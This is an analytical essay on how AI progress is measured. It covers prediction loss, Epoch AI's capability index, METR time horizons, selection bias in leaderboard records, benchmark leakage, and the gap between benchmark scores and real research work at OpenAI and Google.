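Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is one half, and 4.6 if p is 1 percent. The model's prediction loss is the average over many tokens. A model with a prediction loss of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

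Loss has a true zero and a fixed unit, so its scale stays the same as long as it is measured on the same text. Researchers can only estimate the lowest achievable loss, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. When loss is close to that minimum, a small percentage improvement can close much of the remaining gap, as with silicon solar cells near their efficiency limit.

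Loss alone is also a poor measure of what a model can do. Psychologists who measure reaction times have a similar problem. A person who responds in half the time is exactly twice as fast, and people with shorter reaction times tend to be more intelligent, but we wouldn't call that person twice as intelligent.

### Is there a good vertical axis?

Charts of ECI scores and of time horizons in hours largely show the same thing, although people sometimes cite the first as evidence of steady AI progress and the second as evidence of an explosion. The ECI chart is a fairly straight line, while the time horizon chart curves sharply upwards. In the original ECI study, capability closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

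Critics argue that there is no good scale for plotting AI capability. In their view, a benchmark can reliably show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from the method of measurement.

The ECI uses a logistic curve to determine the size of capability gains, so it assumes that a model rising from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark gains as much capability as one rising from 88 to 95 percent. Under the cumulative normal curve, another standard choice in educational testing, the second gain is about a fifth smaller than the first. Both curves can fit the same scores well. The ECI also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

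In practice, the choice of curve changes the chart very little. Each model's ECI has a correlation of 0.97 with its rank among all models. Critics find this worrying because ranks cannot measure speed. A company that split one large improvement into ten small releases would climb ten ranks instead of one.

Benchmark designers write tests to separate the models of their day, so the tests change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while newer tests exaggerated small differences between models, the slowdown could fail to show in the best scores. The ECI can correct for such tests, but only if it uses the right curve and enough models have informative scores on both old and new tests.

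The time horizon has a different weakness, because whether its growth counts as exponential progress depends on whether hours or tasks are the natural unit. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the raw percentage of tasks completed, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 6 percentage points. Tenfold growth a year is therefore equivalent to gaining about 20 percentage points a year on one test.

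Measuring progress by the length of the time horizon leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. By this measure, that one update was a larger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Critics suggest that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. An adult answers a times-table question in a second but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one from a doctoral exam. If so, the exponential growth in horizons comes from how human working time increases with difficulty, and models' ability may be rising closer to linearly.

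Epoch AI accepts part of this. In its *FAQ*, it compares the ECI to an IQ test and calls the index's absolute values meaningless. But it maintains that the scale is linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change of slope means progress has sped up or slowed down. Other things that people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

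Some evidence supports Epoch AI's position. The fit uses no release dates or information about computing power, yet the frontier still rises in an orderly way. The researchers also used about 60 percent of the models that METR had measured to convert capability into time horizons, and kept the rest to check the result. Capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62 percent.

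At 14 ECI points a year and 5 points per doubling, horizons should double every 4.3 months. The observed doubling time of 3.6 months is fairly close, given how rough the conversion is.

This agreement is good evidence that both scales measure something broader than skill at particular tests. It doesn't show that either scale has evenly spaced points, because two scales with the same distortion would agree just as well. Epoch AI's claim about impressiveness is also hard to check. One could ask experienced users to compare pairs of upgrades without seeing the scores, and test whether equal ECI gaps seem equally large to them. Until somebody does this, it seems right to trust the ECI to rank models, to trust it less on whether one gap is much larger than another, and to be suspicious of small changes in slope.

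### The acceleration of 2024

Large changes in slope are harder to dismiss. The record for models without reasoning rose by 6 ECI points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, and many people took this as independent confirmation of the acceleration.

The critics have an alternative explanation for the acceleration. Around the same time, designers published many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do especially well. This could produce an acceleration even if AI improved at a constant rate in each skill. Suppose AI improves by 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. A set of tests that gives knowledge a weight of 80 percent and reasoning 20 percent will show progress of 7 points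 a year. If later tests reverse those weights, they will show 13.

The steepness of the benchmarks is consistent with this explanation. In the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep without the part of the calculation that pulls all the values closer together.

METR's test may have a similar break between two kinds of task. About the easiest quarter of its tasks are single actions that take people seconds or minutes, while most of the others are longer projects. Progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. A long task is a series of short steps, so small gains in reliability compound. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35 to 60 percent. Steady improvement therefore looks faster on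 long tasks than on short ones.

Epoch AI looked for the same change in other measures and found it in the time horizon and in an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Critics point out that WeirdML is a shallow benchmark, and shallow benchmarks should show no acceleration if steepness is the cause. This objection is reasonable, but a single benchmark is weak evidence for either side. The original study's test for accelerations also assumes one sudden change of speed, and Epoch AI notes that real changes may be more gradual.

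The critics' explanation doesn't fully account for the gains. GPT-4.5, the last record holder without reasoning, scored 137.6, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.7. That 5.1-point gap equals most of a year's progress at the older rate. Both scores come from the same fit to the same collection of benchmarks, so new tests introduced between the two releases can't explain it. Reasoning brought a real improvement on the kinds of problem in the tests, but it is less clear how much of that improvement extends to other kinds of work. For a customer who wants all ten steps done, going from 35 to 60 percent is also a real gain, regardless of how much each step improved.

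A better test would keep the mix of benchmarks fixed. Researchers could run models from before and after 2024 on a set of tasks with the same balance of subjects and a wide range of difficulty, then fit both trends again. If the acceleration still appeared, a change in the tests could not explain it.

### Anthropic after October 2025

In November 2026 METR reported a further acceleration. With access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the capabilities of the company's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says that Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI had also about doubled.

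The estimate is a ratio of two rates, so it doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, and it avoids the most common mistake with ECI figures. But it does assume that a point represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Anthropic's models scored below 150 before October 2025 and mostly above it afterwards. If a point above 150 represents half as much capability as a point below it, there was no acceleration.

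Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The best models in February 2024 and June 2026 were both Anthropic's, Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's best was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 146.9, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro led with 150.3. Progress before and after that autumn, in points a year, was:

| | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
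|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

Both rows begin and end with the same models. Anthropic's ratio is higher mainly because the company was 3.4 points behind in autumn 2025 and then caught up. Extending the second period to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 raises the ratios to 1.9 and 1.5, though this score comes from a later fit. The public figures are consistent with METR's for Anthropic, but a good part of its speed-up seems to come from overtaking another company, and AI as a whole sped up less.

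These ratios are sensitive to uncertainty in the scores. The 90 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from 145.2 to 148.3, and moving from one end to the other changes Anthropic's first ratio from 2.1 to 1.5. The mix of skills that the benchmarks test could also matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If newer benchmarks focus more on coding, Anthropic's scores will rise faster than its models' general ability.

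METR saw much more than these scores, but outsiders can't examine most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

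Anthropic also keeps its own version of the ECI. *Epoch AI*, a short profile of the research group, explains that this version's numbers aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because it relies mostly on internal benchmarks with few links to the public ones.

METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. No choice of axis could confirm this, because a faster rise in scores would look the same if more computing power or more staff caused it.

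### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a history of its base models' prediction loss on the company's own code. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025.

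This finding is more reliable than the other two because loss has a fixed unit and does not depend on fitted difficulties or a changing set of benchmarks. "Seven times as fast" can be taken literally if the text stayed the same. This is worth checking in any such series, because AI now writes much of the code at leading companies, and code written by one model may be easier for the next to predict.

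Standard scaling laws make the acceleration more surprising. These are formulas that relate loss to the computing power used in training, usually in the form

loss = E + A / X^k

where X is computing power, E is the lowest achievable loss, and A and k are constants. Take k = 0.05 as an illustration. Lowering the removable part of the loss, A / X^k, from 1.0 to 0.9 then takes about 8 times as much computing power. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 takes about 87 times as much, although the fall is the same size. A company that kept multiplying its computing power at a steady rate would therefore see its loss fall more and more slowly. If one measured progress by the computing power that the old methods would have needed, OpenAI's speed-up would be even greater than sevenfold.

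None of this measures how much more capable the models became. A fall in loss might come from predicting the layout of code slightly better or from understanding what the code is for. The series also covers only one company and one kind of text. It is strong evidence that OpenAI found much better ways to train base models in 2026, but weak evidence that the usefulness of AI as a whole grew seven times as fast.

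### Why the top score is usually too high

Every axis has one more distortion, which comes from looking only at the best result. Suppose that ten systems are equally good, and that each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some systems will be lucky, and the luckiest will come first. On average its score will be about 3 points too high, even though no individual score is biased. The exaggeration grows with the number of systems:

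| Equally good systems | Average exaggeration of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Records in a field without progress rose by these same best-of-n averages, but here the draws are measurement errors, so nobody can use the gain.

An error of 2 points is realistic for the ECI. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. In August 2026, four models had scores between 161.0 and 162.5. If they were equally good and their errors were independent, the leader's score would be about 2 points too high, or nearly two months of progress at the current trend. The models were scored on many of the same tests, so their errors are probably not independent and the exaggeration is probably smaller.

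Real differences between systems also reduce it. If the systems' true abilities have a standard deviation of s and the errors one of e, a system that leads the average will, when tested again, keep on average

s² / (s² + e²)

of its lead. This assumes that both follow normal distributions. When s and e are equal, half of the lead disappears. When true abilities vary three times as much as the errors do, only a tenth of it does.

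If every record is exaggerated by the same amount, the slope of the trend doesn't change. The slope becomes too steep if the number of competitors grows, or if the errors grow as models approach the limits of the tests. On most AI benchmarks, testers can easily correct the exaggeration by running the winning model again and publishing the second score, which wasn't selected for being high.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

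Developers can also create the competitors themselves. LMArena operates Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies could privately test many variants of a model there and release only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

If those 27 had been equally good, with an error of 10 rating points each, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to show that luck alone could separate entries. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and other models ranked between them.

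LMArena replied that testing before release was open to every developer and helps them find the version that people prefer. It said that it doesn't let companies report their highest test score, because it publishes ratings only for the models they release. It also objected to treating all variants as equally good, arguing that the same reasoning would imply that the best three-point shooter in professional basketball is merely lucky.

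The reply is right that variants differ and that choosing the best one can yield a better model. How well it answers the criticism depends on which votes the published rating includes. If the rating uses only votes cast after release, the luck from private testing disappears, just as it does when a tester runs the winner again. If it includes the votes that led the company to pick that variant, some of that luck remains.

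A company that privately tests 27 variants also learns what voters like, perhaps longer answers or a friendlier tone, and can build its model to suit them. Fresh votes can't remove this effect. The rating still accurately measures how much voters like the model, but it becomes a worse proxy for the model's ability at anything else. Companies that test more also gain more, so the ranking partly reflects which companies had the time and money for testing.

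The ECI leaves out ratings of this kind because its method requires scores between 0 and 1, but developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. Such tuning would make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. To limit this, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and reports those scores whether or not they are flattering.

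### Leaked questions and saturation

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, because benchmarks often appear on the internet, where developers collect training text. If a model has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, a true score of 60 percent becomes 64 percent. Leaks make old benchmarks look easier each year even if nothing else changes. Designers can keep the questions secret, as they do for much of FrontierMath, or write new ones after a model's training has ended.

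Benchmarks also saturate, usually within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Near the maximum score, small differences in score mean large differences in estimated capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 52 percent corresponds to a gain of 0.4 ECI points, while going from 96 to 98 percent corresponds to 3.4. A few lucky answers or errors in the answer key can then make a model appear months more or less advanced.

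METR's tasks reached this stage early in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the 95 percent interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had estimated rather than measured how long many of them take humans.

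The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace, so METR could hardly tell a model on trend from one half a year ahead. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

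## Whether AI records track useful work

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, warned that the AI systems of the day could not reliably do even fairly simple remote office work, such as an executive assistant's. METR wrote that capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, but that it did not know how this translated into real-world impact. There is now more evidence, some of it from inside the companies that build the models, but people who have read it disagree about what it means.

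### Long tasks and judgement tasks

Early in 2026, leading models outgrew METR's task suite, which had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the time-horizon chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The record kept rising on the long tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

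Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. METR's own researchers, who do this for a living, scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

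The models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A count of useful designs doesn't show this improvement, because it stays at zero until a model produces something that a researcher would run. The count could start to rise rapidly or stay at zero for years, and we can't tell which from two verbal grades a year apart. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

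METR still has reasons to concentrate on software. In AXRP's 2025 interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein explains that METR worries most about dangers that depend on skill in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, that developers work hardest on these skills, and that a computer can check the answers. He accepts that developers' focus on these skills makes AI look more capable in other fields than it is, but expects that methods that work on software may carry over to those fields with some effort.

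Models are also easier to train on tasks that are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a way to recognise success. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration of 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics. Records on easily checked tasks therefore measure the kind of work on which AI should improve fastest.

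### Constant and widening gaps

Like the air speed record before the mid-1950s, a benchmark record can show the right growth rate while being far above ordinary performance. Suppose the time horizon on benchmarks is always k times the horizon on real work. Real work then simply runs behind the benchmark by

lag = doubling time × log2(k)

With a 33-fold gap and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag is about 18 months.

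If k grows, the record overstates the growth rate as well as the level. Measured in doublings per month, k's growth rate is the benchmark horizon's rate minus the real-work horizon's rate. For example, if the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real one every 5, k doubles about every 13 months. The lag between the benchmark and real work then lengthens every year, so no fixed correction can turn a benchmark trend into a forecast of useful work.

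Both patterns appear in METR's 2025 comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* METR took nine existing benchmarks, measured or estimated how long people need for the questions, and calculated horizons from published scores. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were all around one to three hours and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. METR put computer use about two years behind. The formula gives nearly the same answer, since a 50-fold gap with a four-month doubling time is a lag of 23 months.

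Self-driving improved more slowly, with the distance that Tesla's software could drive between failures doubling only about every 20 months. If the horizon on software tasks doubles every four months, the ratio between the two doubles about every five months.

A gap can also close suddenly when it has one specific cause. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use tests, traces 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking would raise the horizon a great deal, even if reasoning and planning didn't improve.

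These figures were rough to begin with and are now a few model generations old. Many benchmarks had no measured human times. Where only an overall score was available, METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. All the evidence except the self-driving data came from benchmarks. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real tasks in the same field, because benchmarks are cheap to run and score. It therefore could not say how large the gap between benchmarks and real work was, or whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in rates of progress.

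Even within software, a model that can do longer tasks can't necessarily do more valuable ones, so its time horizon may be a poor measure of economic value. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, the success of OpenAI's model o1 had no significant relation to what a job paid, which is what a customer thought the work was worth.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes data on tasks that its researchers had handed to coding agents. These tasks are closer to useful work than any benchmark, because somebody wanted the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human help. The last column shows how much the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose over the seven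 months.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

OpenAI's agents perform far below their benchmark level. A model with a time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks should nearly always succeed at a three-hour task, but the agents failed at more than half of the three-hour tasks they were given. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

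The growth rate, however, is close to METR's benchmark trend. In METR's 2025 work, doubling a model's horizon typically multiplied its odds of success on a task of fixed length by about 1.8. By that standard, the rises in the table equal 1.7 and 2.1 doublings in seven months, or one doubling every 3.3 to 4 months, compared with 3.6 months for the benchmark trend. This is consistent with a constant gap, but the match is so close partly by luck, because the factor of 1.8 comes from older models and different tasks.

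The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore move the average even if the agents stayed the same. If all tasks were of these two kinds, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 30 to 60 percent would raise the overall success rate from 41 to 57 percent.

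The mix of tasks could also bias the trend downwards, since people give harder work to an assistant that has done well. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than one in March.

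The September post also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents failed at 65 percent of tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true, because the announcement is about what is possible on well-defined tasks and the failure rate is measured on the tasks researchers actually give to agents.

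### Ramez Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark trends badly mislead people about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. Naam estimates each model's 80 percent horizon from its ECI score and compares it with the 80 percent horizon on the company's internal work. The benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

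Naam also gives larger ratios. The best model of any company on 1 September had an estimated 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio of 133 compares one company's daily work with the whole industry's best benchmark result, so the ratio of 33, which matches the model to the work, is the fairer measure of the gap. Ratios of 111 and 114 compare the internal figures with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. They test that forecast and don't show whether the benchmark record is sound.

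Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. At 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Both this and the rapid growth in the table above can be right, although they seem to conflict.

To see how, draw a separate line through the two success rates for March and the two for October, using the logistic curve that METR uses and placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The results are rough, particularly at 80 percent, which is well above all four rates:

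| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon barely moved. Success rose most on the longer tasks, which flattened the line, and a flatter line reaches 80 percent only at much shorter lengths. The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the calculation is probably roughly right. It suggests that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The limited gain in dependability may matter more to a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it.

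### Three objections

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into a time horizon. The conversion is imprecise, but it would have to be wrong by five doublings to create a 33-fold gap. At the launch rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, that is an error of 25 points, more than the index rose in the two years before GPT-5. Naam's ratio is also close to METR's direct measurements. In those, a working week at 50 percent success corresponds to about 8 hours at 80 percent, while Naam's ratio implies about 6.6 hours.

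Errors in the human times can't explain the gap either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent and so make the gap slightly larger. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but this bias remains untested.

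A better version of this objection is about the 80 percent horizons themselves. If critics are right that METR's figures are off by a factor of ten, and the error makes the horizons too long, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what AI can do at work. This does little to undermine the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's work with OpenAI's own models, but it matters more for claims about the whole industry. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra in public scores was a modest 5 ECI points, or about one doubling. Companies also use unreleased models, and Mowshowitz reports that including them raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. But we can't tell from a faster-rising index whether the gap between index and work is smaller at Anthropic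 than at OpenAI. For that, Anthropic would have to publish success rates on its researchers' tasks, as Naam urges.

The third objection, that some of the tasks may be impossible, is the most damaging to Naam's headline number. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but a researcher at work may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there or use a file it has no permission to open.

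Suppose that 19 percent of tasks are impossible for such reasons. To succeed at 80 percent of all tasks, an agent must then complete nearly 99 percent of the possible ones. If success falls at METR's usual rate as tasks get longer, this requirement makes the 80 percent horizon about 32 times shorter. A fairly small share of impossible tasks could therefore produce almost the whole ratio of 33, even if the agents were exactly as good as the benchmark implies.

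At 50 percent success, the same impossible requests shorten the horizon much less, by a factor of 1.7. If a working week on METR's tasks means 40 hours at 50 percent success, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above. Accounting for impossible requests would still leave a gap of about tenfold, so most of the difference at this level must have other causes, such as vague instructions, unfamiliar code and standards that no automatic check covers.

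Impossible tasks don't easily explain a widening gap, because a constant share of them would shorten the horizon by the same factor in every month. The share would have to grow. That might happen if researchers make less realistic requests as they come to trust the agents, but nobody has shown that it did.

### From finished tasks to saved time

An agent does useful work only if it saves somebody time or does something that would otherwise be left undone. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saves time by recruiting 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports this result alongside the exponential growth in time horizons over the same period.

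The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Their mistake weakens the evidence from every survey in which people report how much AI helps them. The trial was small, though, and its developers had the least to gain from AI because they already knew their code thoroughly. A newcomer to the same project might have gained a good deal. The models it used are also long out of date.

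METR (2026) followed this with an update in February. The newer data suggested a speed-up, but the margins of error included no change. The experiment had also become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks where they would miss AI most.

Such choices hide the benefit the trial is meant to measure. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent, but the trial will find no saving if the developer keeps out the tasks that AI speeds up. The later result is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though the size of the error is unknown. METR has also begun to estimate time savings from transcripts of agents at work. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but someone has to guess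 how long the work would have taken without it.

Speeding up some of the tasks in a project speeds up the whole project by less. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's week and agents reduce that to nothing, the researcher can do at most 1.67 times as much. OpenAI wrote in September that its overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of code written and experiments run. Spending is an even weaker guide to output. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. This shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth having, but not how much they achieve.

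Useful work may also rise faster than the record. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing that a moderate rise in the ECI led to a large rise in the research labour that AI supplies. This is plausible, because an agent that is slightly too unreliable to use contributes nothing, and a small improvement can make it worth using every day. On this reading, research has already sped up about twofold without running short of computing power for experiments. But the argument depends on METR's estimate of how much AI contributed, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for that estimate.

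### Which kind of gap the evidence favours

There is strong evidence of a large gap. It appears at both OpenAI and Google, holds despite the objections to the ECI, and is probably around tenfold or more at 50 percent success. A time horizon of a week does not mean that an AI can do a week of unsupervised office work.

For well-specified technical tasks at 50 percent success, the evidence slightly favors a roughly constant gap. The gap was roughly constant on the computer-use benchmarks of 2025, and the odds of success on OpenAI's tasks rose about as fast as METR's trend would predict. But the OpenAI comparison covers only one company and seven months, and fitting each month separately gives a doubling time of five months instead of 3.6, which would mean the gap is slowly widening.

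Naam's claim of a widening gap is the better reading of the figures so far at 80 percent success. Nobody has measured a rate of progress for judgement tasks. The training methods give a reason to expect slower progress on those tasks, but performance still improved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year.

More months of the same data would help a lot. If the real horizon doubles every five months and the benchmark horizon every 3.6, the gap between them grows only 1.5-fold in seven months, a change small enough for the choice of curve to hide. In two years it would grow 3.6-fold. To detect that, a company would need to keep a random sample of the tasks its staff hand over, have people judge the results and mark the impossible requests, and rerun older agents on the same sample so that a change in the tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the agents.

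## Comparing AI records with records in other technologies

Even an AI record that tracked useful work perfectly would be hard to compare with a record for ships or superconductors, because the two have no unit in common and most AI scores have no natural unit at all. Some comparisons don't need a common unit, and it helps to identify these before dividing one growth rate by another.

### What survives a change of scale

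Suppose someone replaces every score x in a series with f(x), where f is strictly increasing, meaning that f(a) is greater than f(b) exactly when a is greater than b. Taking logarithms and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit are both examples.

A result is a record if it beats every earlier result. Rescaling the results with a strictly increasing function f doesn't change which ones are records, because xn > xi exactly when f(xn) > f(xi). The record dates therefore stay the same, as does any measure of clustering that uses only the time between records.

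The lag between two groups also stays the same. When the trailing group first reaches level L, its lag is the time since the leading group first reached L. The leading group's record was at least L exactly when f(record) was at least f(L), so both scales give the same date and the same lag.

Speed and acceleration do change. If x rises at speed v with acceleration a, calculus gives

speed of f(x) = f′(x) × v

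acceleration of f(x) = f″(x) × v² + f′(x) × a

Progress that is steady on one scale (a = 0) speeds up on any scale where f″ is positive and slows down on any scale where f″ is negative.

In a hypothetical series, the record is 100, 110 and 120 in three successive years. Another laboratory converts the same results with f(x) = 2^((x − 100)/10) and reports them as 1, 2 and 4. A year later the record reaches 150, which the other laboratory reports as 32. A rival's best result that year is 110, or 2 on the converted scale.

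| | Read as 100, 110, 120, 150 | Read as 1, 2, 4, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a record | all four | all four |
| Rival's lag in the last year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Growth from the second year to the third | 9 percent | 100 percent |
| Gains in the first two steps | 10, then 10 | 1, then 2 |
| Final jump, measured against a straight line | 2 years | 17.7 years |

The jump is an exception because it is a length of time but still depends on the scale. Calculating it requires extending the earlier trend, and a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. If the second laboratory fitted an exponential instead, it would also get a jump of two years. A jump in years therefore stays the same when the scale changes only if the assumed trend changes too.

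This invariance holds only for a strictly increasing function, which a benchmark near its maximum doesn't provide. Two models that both score 100 percent tie even if one is much better, so the later record isn't counted. Switching to a different test can also change which results are records, because the new test may rank the models in another order. The invariance doesn't extend to means either. If three developers are at 100, 110 and 150, their mean is 120. On the other scale they are at 1, 2 and 32, with a mean of 11.7, which corresponds to about 135 on the first scale. The median is the same developer on both scales, so a comparison with the typical result should use the median.

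### Conditions for each kind of comparison

| Comparison | What the scale must provide | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| When records came and how they cluster | order | complete dates and one rule for ties |
| How far one group trails another | order | both groups on the same scale, and the same milestone in both technologies |
| Size of jumps in years | differences | a well-established earlier trend and a stated curve |
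| Growth rates | a true zero | quantities that mean the same thing on both sides |

Lags deserve wider use because they require so little data. One useful lag is the time between a record and the public being able to buy something as good. For silicon solar cells, this lag is more than 25 years. The record cell reached about 25 percent efficiency at the end of the 1990s, and LONGi now claims the same figure for a mass-produced panel, though part of the delay arises because a panel is always less efficient than its cells. In AI, the lag is often zero. Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record with the version that customers could use on the day of its release. The lag is longer if counted from when a developer first had the model internally, but it is still far shorter than 25 years.

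We can learn something about AI from this without knowing what a point of ECI is worth. However, the comparison has to use the same milestone for each technology. Using the date of first sale for AI but the date of wide use for solar panels would make AI look faster than it is.

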